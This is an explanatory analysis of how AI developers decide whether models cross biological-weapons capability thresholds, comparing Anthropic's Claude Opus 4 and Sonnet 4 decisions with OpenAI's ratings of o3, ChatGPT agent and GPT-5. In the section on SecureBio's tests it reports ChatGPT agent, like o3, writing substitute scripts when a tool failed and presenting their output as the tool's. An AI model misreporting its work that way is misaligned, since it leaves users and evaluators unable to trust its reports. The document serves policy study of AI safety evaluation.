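# Do AI developers reach the same verdict on equally dangerous models? Capability threshold determinations compared

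## What is a threshold determination, and who makes it?

A threshold determination is an AI developer's decision on whether one of its models has become capable enough in a dangerous field to need stronger safeguards. The developer decides under its safety framework, a policy it wrote and published itself, which names the dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first safety framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own. Twelve companies had a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, the non-profit AI safety organisation that first proposed such policies. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are stated levels of a dangerous ability at which the developer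 has to strengthen its safeguards. The thresholds most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all made determinations about models of broadly similar ability. Each company applied its own threshold to its own model, so two equally dangerous models would not necessarily get the same treatment. Following a determination from beginning to end helps show where the treatment can differ.

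### From threat model to safeguards

A threshold determination starts with a threat model, an account of who might use the model to cause a catastrophe, how they might do it, and what obstacles they face today. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company's main biological concern is terrorists outside any state programme who use known agents, and its tests cover five stages of such an attack, from the first idea to the release of the agent.

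The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the point at which a model's help would make the harm markedly more likely. No company can ask volunteers to build a weapon, so its testers test for related abilities instead. They ask the model written questions about laboratory work, have specialists probe it for dangerous advice, or run an uplift trial, in which some people attempt a related task with the model and others without it. The difference between the two groups' results is the uplift. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), testers use versions of the model without its safety training, because an attacker may get around the model's refusals, or may steal its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and remove the refusals. OpenAI does much the same.

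A threshold determination is the developer's judgement of what a model's test scores imply about the threshold. The scores alone are not enough to decide this, because a model may answer virology questions better than most virologists and still be of little use to a beginner at a laboratory bench. If the developer decides that the model has reached the threshold, it must have safeguards against misuse of the deployed model, theft of the weights, or both. The required strength of these safeguards varies by company. The developer usually publishes the evidence in a system card, a report that accompanies the model's release.

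### Three wordings of one danger

In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a threshold for help with biological weapons, either alone or as part of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic's was CBRN-3, and a model that reached it needed its ASL-3 safeguards. OpenAI's was High capability. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels (CCLs). Its CCL was CBRN uplift 1, which *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) set out in February and *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) reworded in September.

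| Threshold | Who gets the help | What help | To what end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | "significantly help" | "create/obtain and deploy CBRN weapons" |
| OpenAI, High | "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "create known biological or chemical threats" |
| Google DeepMind, February | "a low-resourced actor" | "significantly assist" with "dual-use scientific protocols" | "substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event" |
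| Google DeepMind, September | "low to medium resourced actors" | "uplift in reference scenarios" | "expected harm at severe scale" |

The thresholds differ most in how they describe the actor. Anthropic and OpenAI describe a person's training, while Google DeepMind describes their resources. In an appendix, Anthropic adds that its imagined attackers have funding and up to a year, but start without specialist knowledge. A rich group without a biologist would therefore fall within Anthropic's threshold and arguably outside Google DeepMind's February wording. A trained microbiologist with no money would fall outside Anthropic's threshold and arguably within Google DeepMind's.

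None of the companies quantifies the help, and each measures it against a different baseline. Anthropic uses the online resources available in 2023, OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind, from September, uses a world without generative AI.

The thresholds differ in the harm they cover. OpenAI's stops at the creation of a known threat, whereas Anthropic's summary table also includes deploying the weapon. Anthropic's appendix has a looser version, "obtaining, producing, or deploying", under which help with any one of these would be enough. Google DeepMind's threshold is based on casualties. A model that could guide a novice through making an agent but couldn't help spread it would reach OpenAI's threshold and Anthropic's under the appendix wording, but might not reach Google DeepMind's.

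The wording of thresholds also changes over time. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) had dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from the company's novice threshold and limited it to weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages".

### How far the developers agreed

The companies regarded these differences as slight. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a May 2025 brief from the industry association Frontier Model Forum, compared the biological thresholds of six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It reported an emerging consensus on "non-expert uplift", meaning whether a model can significantly enable people "with limited scientific expertise" to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with the other resources available to them.

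That consensus was limited. The Frontier Model Forum conceded that "significant" was ambiguous, so each developer had to use its own judgement, which could make companies harder to compare. It did not specify which baseline to use or what combination of evidence would show that a model had crossed the threshold. Developers also differ in how they describe the non-expert and what that person must be able to do. Anthropic's attacker with a basic science background looks a good deal like the one Microsoft calls medium-skilled, and Amazon's threshold requires that the novice could "reliably" produce and deploy the weapon, a condition OpenAI's does not include.

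The members had not agreed on what should happen at the threshold either. Because advice alone does not provide a laboratory or dangerous materials, the Forum recommended using the threshold mainly to inform decisions about further risk assessment or safeguards, which are very different consequences for a company with a product to launch. xAI was not among the six, and METR notes that xAI's framework, unlike most, relies heavily on numerical benchmark scores.

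### Who decides

At Anthropic, staff compile a Capability Report and send it to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Those two make the final determination. Anthropic's 2025 policy required them to share a decision to release a model, and the report behind it, with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that the company consults on changes to the policy. They did not need approval from either.

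OpenAI's equivalent report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders whom top management appoints for one-year terms. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and recommends what to do about it. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision. OpenAI says management can also act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

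Google DeepMind gave the job to internal councils. Under its February framework, bodies such as the AGI Safety Council reviewed and approved the company's response whenever test results set off an alert. The September text refers more vaguely to "the appropriate governance function".

In 2025, outsiders could supply evidence and opinions, but no outside body had to agree to any of these decisions. Anthropic promised to seek input from external experts and to commission a roughly annual review, but the reviewers were to check whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right. OpenAI promised independent testing of a model's capabilities only "when available and feasible", and only if it thought deeper testing was warranted. Google DeepMind said it might use external evaluators.

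The companies also had a good deal of control over whether to make a determination. Anthropic required full testing only for a model "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. It defined that as a fourfold rise in effective compute (a measure combining the computing power used in training with efficiency gains) or six months of accumulated improvements. The Responsible Scaling Officer could order full testing in other cases. OpenAI left doubtful cases to the Safety Advisory Group.

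In its 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends that third parties, rather than developers, decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are good enough. Its reason is that one developer's view of sound risk assessment "may be very different from another's". Under the same policy, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer still make the ultimate determination.

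### What counts as proof

Results near a threshold are often ambiguous, so developers need a rule for handling doubt. Suppose a company sets its biological threshold at 100 on a scale of uplift, and its model scores 95, with a margin of error from 85 to 110. Whether the model gets the stronger safeguards depends on the standard of proof, which sets how strong the evidence must be and whether it must show that the model is above the threshold or below it.

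Anthropic's rule in 2025 was to apply stricter safeguards unless it could rule the danger out. To keep a model on ordinary safeguards, Anthropic had to map the likely threats, produce strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, try seriously to draw those skills out, and forecast how far later improvements might raise the results. If it could not do all this, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". The invented model would therefore get the stricter safeguards, because its range reaches 110. In a precautionary designation like this, a company treats a model as over the threshold without having found that it is. Anthropic expected that this could last for "a substantial period".

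The opposite rule is to withhold the safeguards until the company can confirm the danger. Under this rule, the invented model would not get the safeguards, because its range begins at 85. OpenAI came closer to this rule in its 2025 framework, though it never stated what to do in cases of doubt. It sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests. If a model stays below them, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks High capability. If the model exceeds them, the group still makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence and can ask for deeper research before deciding.

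That leaves room for caution, which OpenAI used in August 2026 when it tightened security around an unreleased model called Astra. The company explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached Critical, the level above High, in cybersecurity. So a framework is an imperfect guide to the standard a company will apply to a given model.

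Google DeepMind adds an intermediate stage. Its early-warning evaluations have an alert threshold, set so that a model reaches it before the CCL. After an alert, the company studies how close the model is to the CCL and draws up a response plan. The plan may include stronger safeguards or a halt to deployment, but if the model is found to be far from the CCL, it may contain only more testing. If the alert threshold were 80, the invented model would set off the alert and the company would investigate. Google DeepMind did not specify how sure it had to be at the end of the investigation. In its September framework, it acknowledged that its assessments would often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

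The choice of rule also changes how poor testing affects a company. Crude tests have a wide margin of error, so a company that has to rule the danger out pays for safeguards that better tests might have shown to be unnecessary. If it has to rule the danger in, that uncertainty leaves its model unrestricted, and it has less commercial reason to improve its tests. Under an alert system, the effect depends largely on where the company sets the alert line and whether it releases the model while the study is still under way.

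### Three kinds of consistency

Two developers can be consistent by giving the same verdict on the same capability, requiring the same standard of proof, or applying the same safeguards after the same verdict. They can be consistent in any two of these ways but not the third. For example, two companies, Alder and Birch, might own exact copies of one model, with the threshold again at 100.

Both companies apply safeguards unless they can rule out the danger, and both would apply the same safeguards to a model over the threshold. Alder runs a large trial, gets a range of 88 to 98 and clears its copy. Birch's small trial gives a range of 85 to 110, so Birch treats its copy as over the threshold. The companies follow the same rule but reach different verdicts on the same capability.

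With a stronger model, both companies might get a range of 120 to 140. Alder still applies safeguards unless it can rule the danger out, while Birch now waits until it can confirm the danger. Because the whole range is above the threshold of 100, both find the model over the threshold and install the same protections. Nobody could tell from this outcome that their standards of proof differ. The difference would change the verdict only for a weaker model whose range straddled 100.

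In the last case, the range is still 120 to 140, and both companies use Alder's rule again. Both announce that the model is over the threshold. Alder filters out dangerous answers and protects the weights against criminal hackers. Birch trains its copy to refuse dangerous requests but adds no protection for the weights, so its copy is easier to steal.

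## Why did Anthropic apply ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 but not to Claude Sonnet 4?

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. ASL-3 is the set of safeguards that Anthropic's policy requires at its CBRN-3 threshold. Every earlier Claude model had been under ASL-2, the baseline.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models calls applying ASL-3 to Opus 4 a "precautionary, provisional action". Anthropic had not found that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, but it could not "clearly rule out" that the model needed ASL-3. For Sonnet 4, Anthropic decided that the relevant abilities had not improved enough to require ASL-3. It judged both models against the same threshold and under the same rule, so differences between frameworks cannot explain any inconsistency between the two decisions.

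### A plan that came before the results

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided to apply ASL-3 safeguards to its "next, most advanced model" even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. It made this decision after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7 under ASL-2 earlier in 2025. Anthropic had judged Sonnet 3.7 "sufficiently far below" the threshold, but the model had done somewhat better than its predecessors on weapons-related test tasks, and the company expected later models to approach the threshold soon. It wanted to have the safeguards ready before they became compulsory and to start refining them.

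That plan favoured caution for Opus 4 before the final results were in. Anthropic could apply ASL-3 to Opus 4 without a bad result, but it needed good results to keep Sonnet 4 on ASL-2.

Anthropic's in-house group for testing dangerous capabilities, the Frontier Red Team, tested several snapshots of each model (versions saved at different points in training) and compiled all their scores in a report. A second internal team, Alignment Stress Testing, criticised the report before the company made its determination. The threshold covered four types of weapon, but the published evidence is almost entirely about biological weapons. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own, and it left nuclear and radiological testing to a US government agency, whose results it does not publish. It also keeps some of its biological criteria and results secret.

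### The planning trial

The most direct evidence came from an uplift trial. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups could also use Opus 4 or Sonnet 4, with extended reasoning and research tools and without safeguards. Two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor, supplied the participants, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

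The control group scored 25% on average (± 13 points), the Sonnet 4 group 42% (± 11) and the Opus 4 group 63% (± 13). Anthropic measured uplift as the assisted group's average divided by the control group's:

- Opus 4: 63 ÷ 25 ≈ 2.5
- Sonnet 4: 42 ÷ 25 ≈ 1.7

The published ratios are 2.53 and 1.70, presumably because Anthropic worked from unrounded scores. Sonnet 3.7's uplift was 1.53 on Deloitte's updated rubric. Every participant in the trial made critical errors, whether or not they used a model.

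Anthropic's threat analysis had put acceptable risk at an uplift of 2.8 or less, and significant additional risk at 5 or more. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8, which its group would have reached by averaging 70% rather than 63%. Anthropic used a similar threshold for the trial to be conservative, although it regards a written plan as much weaker evidence than a real attempt, which also takes materials, persistence and hands-on skill. Even so, it called the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

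When it announced the decision, Anthropic explained that its policy requires stronger safeguards for a model that has reached a capability threshold, or that the company has not yet determined is "sufficiently far below" one. A model can therefore score below the 2.8 line and still get ASL-3. Anthropic did not publish how far below 2.8 a model must score to avoid this. Judging by this trial alone, the cutoff is somewhere between Sonnet 4's 1.70 and Opus 4's 2.53.

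Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave the same explanation to TIME's Billy Perrigo in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* (2025). He said the company was not claiming that Opus 4 was dangerous, only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out". Kaplan also said that Anthropic's modelling suggested a user might be able to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, which is in some tension with the critical errors in every participant's plan.

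Some margin was reasonable because the groups were so small. The control group's average is the denominator of both ratios, so an error in it shifts both results. The possible size of that error depends on what Anthropic's ± figures mean. If they give the range in which the true average probably lies, the control average could be from 12% to 38%. Opus 4's uplift could then be from 1.7 to 5.3, and Sonnet 4's from 1.1 to 3.5. On that reading, the trial could not show that either model's uplift was below the threshold.

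The figures may instead describe the spread of individual scores. The average of nine people is about three times less uncertain than a single person's score, so the control average would be uncertain by only about 4 points. Opus 4's uplift would then run from about 2.1 to 3.0, and Sonnet 4's from about 1.4 to 2.0. Only Opus 4's range would include 2.8, and the trial would support treating the models differently. (Both calculations ignore the uncertainty in the assisted groups' scores, which would widen all the ranges.)

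The trial also could not have shown an uplift of 5, because the control group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have scored only 4 times as high. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also impossible to meet if it meant a gap of 80 percentage points between the groups, since the largest possible gap was 75. Anthropic says that ruling a model in typically takes a human uplift trial, but by these measures this trial probably could not have ruled in any model.

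### The other tests

Anthropic used six other sources of evidence on the ASL-3 threshold.

| Evidence | Anthropic's criterion | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology, task 1 | Below 0.50 rules out; above 0.80 rules in | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | Same | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Expert average of 22.1% | Above it | Above it |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Match or beat experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
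| LAB-Bench, on general laboratory biology | Human level on all four parts | Reached on three | Near on three |
| DNA-screening evasion | Complete success for at least one pathogen | Not met | Not met |
| Expert red-teaming | Experts' judgement of added risk | Substantially higher in places | Some improvement, too little to increase harm |

The long-form virology tasks gave the clearest numerical contrast between the two models. Anthropic developed the tasks with Deloitte and two biosecurity organisations, SecureBio and Signature Science, to test whether a model working as an agent could complete a long process without failing at any step. A score between 0.50 and 0.80 meant the model needed further evaluation. Opus 4 scored above this range on the first task and within it on the second, while Sonnet 4 scored within it on both.

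The VCT, SecureBio's test of practical virology troubleshooting, did little to distinguish the models. Anthropic used the hardest format, in which a model has to pick every correct answer and no incorrect ones. Both new models beat the expert average, but so did Sonnet 3.7, which scored higher than Sonnet 4. All three met Anthropic's stated threshold for this test. The company set the result aside because it considered the test saturated, meaning models now did too well for it to be informative.

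The knowledge questions did not distinguish Opus 4 from Sonnet 4 either. Deloitte staff wrote 33 questions about biological weapons, and graders compared each model's answers with those of novices, people with relevant degrees and experts with doctorates. Both models did better than the experts on 17 questions, compared with 18 for Sonnet 3.7. Those scores were far below the threshold of 27, but Anthropic thought the manual grading made the test unreliable.

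The red-teamers' findings were therefore important. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists spent three days questioning the models, including versions without safety training. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at certain stages of acquiring a weapon, while Sonnet 4 performed much like Sonnet 3.7. But they also found that both models made mistakes serious enough to stop many attackers from succeeding. Several of Anthropic's outside testers said that Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tested before.

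Before releasing Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic had to rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4, which covers models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. This was easier than ruling out the need for ASL-3. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on a set of creative biology questions, compared with 0.37 for Sonnet 4 and 0.41 for Sonnet 3.7. All three models clearly scored below the rule-out threshold on four of six computational biology tasks. An expert who tested Opus 4 for two days found it about as capable as Sonnet 3.7.

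For the creative biology questions, Anthropic averaged the scores over many attempts, reasoning that an attacker could not tell which answer was right. Taking the best of 30 attempts would have raised Opus 4 to 0.81 and Sonnet 4 to 0.74. But for the long-form virology tasks, Anthropic used each model's best result from five attempts. Averaging would have lowered those scores and might have put Sonnet 4, which scored 0.55, below the rule-out line.

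### Does the evidence justify the split?

The results support ranking Opus 4 above Sonnet 4. Opus 4 did better in the planning trial, on both virology tasks and in the red-teamers' judgement, and Sonnet 4 did not beat Opus 4 on any ASL-3 test in the table. It is less clear that Sonnet 4 was far enough below the threshold not to need ASL-3.

Anthropic's rule in 2025 required strong evidence that a model lacked the dangerous ability. Sonnet 4's virology scores did not provide it, since Anthropic's own criteria required further evaluation of a model with those scores. Anthropic correctly said that Sonnet 4 "remains below our rule-in threshold", but a model has to be below the rule-out threshold to be cleared. Opus 4's score on the second virology task was also below the rule-in threshold, and Anthropic counted it as a reason for greater concern.

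The planning trial could have provided the further evaluation, but Anthropic had tested an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 that was "likely less capable" than the released model. The company planned more testing and did not expect it to change the decision.

There is a good argument for Anthropic's confidence. For the released Sonnet 4 to reach an uplift of 2.8, its group would have had to average 70%, which is more than the group using Opus 4 managed. An outdated snapshot probably does not explain a gap of 28 points. But Anthropic had already treated Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 as too close to 2.8, so the released Sonnet 4 would have needed ASL-3 if its uplift fell within a safety margin of unknown width below 2.8.

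That leaves the red-teamers' report and the comparison with Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic had already cleared Sonnet 3.7, and Sonnet 4 was only slightly stronger in the trial and slightly weaker on the VCT and the knowledge questions. If the earlier decision was sound, Anthropic could reasonably treat a similar model the same way. But a company that compares each model with the last can approve a series of small capability increases that together cross the threshold. Anthropic acknowledged this danger when discussing the creative biology questions, warning of a "frog-boiling effect" and declining to treat similar scores as strong evidence of safety.

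Anthropic's documents also differ on how far below the threshold Sonnet 4 was. The system card says Sonnet 4's improvements "remained below" the ASL-3 thresholds of concern. In an otherwise almost identical passage, the ASL-3 report says they "did not approach" those thresholds. The second statement is hard to reconcile with two scores in the zone that required more evaluation.

Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 follows from its rule, while its decision on Sonnet 4 depends much more on expert judgement. That judgement may well have been right, but another company applying the same rule would not have cleared Sonnet 4 on the published scores alone.

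### How Anthropic classed later models

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it was still studying Opus 4 and might return it to ASL-2, but it appears never to have done so. In August, Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 again described ASL-3 as a precaution for both models. Opus 4.1 was not different enough from Opus 4 to require full testing, so the company ran automated tests and no new human trials. Opus 4.1 scored 0.86 and 0.67 on the virology tasks, close to Opus 4's results, which Anthropic now gave as 0.84 and 0.72. The addendum did not settle whether Opus 4 had needed ASL-3. The designation also did not guarantee that the safeguards were always running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports a gap that lasted until April 2026.

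By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, the difficult question was whether a model needed ASL-4. AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) that keeping the model at ASL-3 had been "a non-trivial decision" and that Anthropic was preparing for ASL-4.

In 2026 Anthropic reorganised its chemical and biological thresholds into two categories. CB-1 covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and it replaces much of the old CBRN-3 threshold. CB-2 covers models that can replace the rare specialists whose expertise is now the main obstacle to developing novel weapons. Anthropic continued to treat some models as CB-1 without establishing that they had reached the threshold. These included Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the Sonnet line lost the exemption that Sonnet 4 had.

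Anthropic also became less interested in settling whether a model had crossed the threshold. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July, explains that this matters less if the safeguards are already in place. Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872 on the virology tasks and 0.59 on the VCT. In 2025, a virology score above 0.80 had counted towards ruling a model in. Anthropic now called that level a benchmark of "notable capability", said that it was still hard to be fully confident about CB-1, and applied ASL-3 protections. It ran no uplift trial because it did not consider Opus 5 more dangerous than its strongest model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's wording was firmer by September, when its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, stated that the model "has CB-1 capabilities".

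In 2025, doubt about Opus 4 was enough for Anthropic to treat it as over the CBRN-3 threshold, but in 2026 doubt about the Mythos models did not lead Anthropic to treat them as over CB-2, the higher threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic revised its definition of CB-2 on 26 May 2026, saying that it wanted to track the threat better. In June it judged that Mythos 5 did not reach the threshold, although it called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

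The change in verdict made less practical difference than it might suggest. Anthropic gave the general public only the Fable versions, which carry extra biological safeguards, and reserved the less restricted Mythos versions for vetted users. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that developers now adopt many safeguards through decisions like these, before a model has clearly crossed a threshold. The post proposes formal warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2 to give developers a stated rule for such cases.

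## Why did OpenAI rate ChatGPT agent High in biology but not o3?

In April 2025, OpenAI released o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and judged it below High capability in biology. In July, it released ChatGPT agent, a model from the same family that can also use a web browser and carry out long tasks for a user, and treated it as High. OpenAI explained that a series of small improvements could have carried its models over the threshold. But its published tests show few differences between the two models, and its treatment of GPT-5 in August suggests that OpenAI's standard of proof had changed more than the models' abilities.

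### Four verdicts in four months

o3 and the smaller o4-mini were the first models that OpenAI judged under its April 2025 framework. In the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), the company reported that its Safety Advisory Group had found both models below High in every category. It added that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, a warning it had first given about deep research, its tool for multi-step online research. OpenAI thought o3 could already help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, but it considered this risk limited because such people know so much already.

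OpenAI announced on 18 June 2025, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, that it expected upcoming models to reach High. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* that the company expected this of "some of the successors of our o3".

ChatGPT agent came out a month later. Nolan (2025) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development* that it was the first OpenAI product rated High in biology. OpenAI explained the rating in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). In August, the company published its verdicts on gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download, in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and on the reasoning version of GPT-5 in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

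| Model | Date in 2025 | Verdict in biology | OpenAI's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April | Below High | "do not reach the High threshold" (with o4-mini) |
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July | Treated as High | "we have chosen to take a precautionary approach" |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 August | Below High | "did not reach High capability" |
| GPT-5 | 7 August | Treated as High | "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" |

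OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent or GPT-5 could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It rated both models High as a precaution. Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 was also precautionary.

### What the tests of ChatGPT agent found

OpenAI ran its main biology tests on a "helpful-only" version of ChatGPT agent, which it had trained not to refuse dangerous requests. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, the model scored no higher than earlier models. All of them, including the much weaker GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40%, so beating that average was weak evidence of whether a model was dangerous.

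Another set of questions covered tacit knowledge, which people pick up in the lab or from colleagues and rarely write down. Every model scored above 63%, the 80th-percentile expert score, but none beat the 80% that experts reached when OpenAI took their most common answer to each question.

ChatGPT agent scored higher than any other model tested on ProtocolQA, a set of 108 questions about mistakes in published laboratory procedures, but still below the median expert's 42%. In April, OpenAI had reported 43% for a helpful-only o3 with web access. It later lowered o3's score after doing more to keep the models from finding answers online. So by the figures OpenAI had when it made each decision, o3 scored slightly higher than ChatGPT agent but got the lower rating.

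Eight people from SecureBio also tried the helpful-only agent. They found it roughly as capable as o3 on most tasks, but better on those that benefit from finding and analysing many sources. To look for improvements, they chose questions that o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent also failed the 15 hard questions from the VCT. SecureBio also picked ten questions from World-Class Biology, a test of rare expertise, because they depended on searching the literature, sometimes for a fact that appears in only one paper. ChatGPT agent got four of them right, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

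That result is suggestive, but it rests on only ten questions. If they were all equally hard, a model with o3's 15% success rate would get at least four right about one time in twenty. ChatGPT agent did worse than o3 on two other SecureBio tests, apparently because the product had changed during testing and was answering after about 15 seconds instead of researching at length.

SecureBio's practical tests gave mixed results. ChatGPT agent got partway through a simulated attempt to acquire a pathogen, avoiding an error that had tended to stop earlier models. It got a near-perfect score for designing DNA fragments, but o3 got a perfect score on the same task in SecureBio's later tests for GPT-5. When it could not install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's, as o3 had done after similar failures. Two virologists who spent about ten hours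 with the agent saw more reason for concern. They found that it cited obscure publications more accurately than earlier models and could handle background research, experimental design and protocols in a single request.

OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with the helpful-only version. They rated its success at the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. Its answers to knowledge and troubleshooting questions approached those of a specialist, but it was weaker at tasks that required it to act, such as using biological design tools. The experts thought it would particularly benefit graduate students and researchers from other fields with laboratory experience. An undergraduate with some biology would still need practical skills and judgement, and the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

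This evidence is poorly suited to a threshold that concerns people with only basic training. OpenAI did run a trial with novices, who took one written quiz about a biological weapon with ChatGPT agent and another without it. On one topic, the average score was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. On the other, it was 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without it. But the participants used the agent with its safeguards on, so the trial could not measure how much the unrestricted model would help them.

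Some OpenAI staff described the danger more confidently than the system card did. Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote in a post that Nolan quotes that the risk was "very real". He conceded that the company could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive safeguards.

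### The argument from accumulation

OpenAI justified the High rating by arguing that recent gains could together move a model across the threshold, even if each might seem minor on its own, particularly since OpenAI's earlier models were already on the cusp.

This argument deals with the "frog-boiling" problem that Anthropic warned about in its tests of Claude. Suppose the threshold is 100, tests cannot detect a difference of less than 5 points, and four successive models are at 90, 94, 98 and 102. No model is measurably better than the one before it. A company that asks only whether its latest model is significantly better than the previous one will clear all four, even though the last is above the threshold.

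But accumulation does not explain why a company should start taking precautions with one model rather than another. In the example, the company could reasonably start at 94, 98 or 102, depending on how much margin it wanted. To choose, it would need to know roughly where the threshold was and how close each model had come. OpenAI's threshold is hard to locate even in principle. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that it is unclear whether a High model has to enable 0.01% of novices or all of them.

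The small improvement from o3 to ChatGPT agent also makes the different ratings harder to justify. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on the virology questions, and its clearest advantage over o3 was on ten questions about finding information in the literature. If the total progress by July was enough to justify precautions, most of that progress had already been made with o3 in April.

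### New abilities or finished safeguards?

The best defence of the different ratings is that ChatGPT agent could do things o3 could not. It combined deep research's long searches with the ability to operate websites and run code in a terminal. Someone planning an attack has to find scattered information, judge which of it is reliable and fit it together, so a model that does all this in one request could be more useful than one that has the same knowledge but cannot. SecureBio's literature questions and the virologists' comments support this view. So does the simulated attempt to acquire a pathogen, where the agent got past an obstacle that had stopped earlier models.

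Still, o3 could already browse the web and run code, and deep research could already carry out long searches when OpenAI first described its models as on the cusp. The seven experts found ChatGPT agent weaker at the tasks that used its new abilities. OpenAI itself based the agent's High rating on "an incremental improvement".

A more sceptical explanation is that OpenAI waited to rate a model High until its safeguards were ready. The company says it will not release a High model until it is confident that it has sufficiently reduced the risks, so rating o3 High in April might have delayed its release. In June, OpenAI said that it had already put early versions of its safeguards on o3 and used what it learned to improve its technical systems and human review process. The UK AI Security Institute also began its safeguard testing on o3, which had an earlier set of protections, before moving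 on to ChatGPT agent. By July, a High rating was much less likely to delay a launch.

The timing fits this explanation but does not prove it. OpenAI never gave the state of its safeguards as a reason for its verdict on o3 or ChatGPT agent. A careful company that expects its models to reach a threshold soon would also build its safeguards early, as Anthropic did before it released Opus 4.

OpenAI still released o3 with a monitor that could block dangerous answers about biology and chemistry. OpenAI tested the monitor on 309 unsafe conversations that its red-teamers had found in about a thousand hours of work, and it missed four. The test did not include attackers who change tactics after being blocked. Because o3 was below High, OpenAI's framework did not require a Safeguards Report, an internal document in which the company argues that a model's protections are sufficient.

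### GPT-5 matched o3 but got the higher rating

GPT-5 is a better test of these explanations because SecureBio found it about as capable as o3. The scores below come from OpenAI's system card.

| SecureBio test | o3 | GPT-5 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 42.0% | 41.4% | 22.6% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 58.3% | 53.7% | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 49.2% | 48.0% | 32.4% |
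| World-Class Biology | 44.1% | 47.6% | Not given |

GPT-5 scored below o3 on three of the four tests, but most of the gaps were small. The helpful-only versions of the two models also scored similarly on SecureBio's longer tasks. On OpenAI's own tests, o3 still had the best score for tacit knowledge, while GPT-5 led by one percentage point on TroubleshootingBench, a new set of questions about unpublished laboratory procedures.

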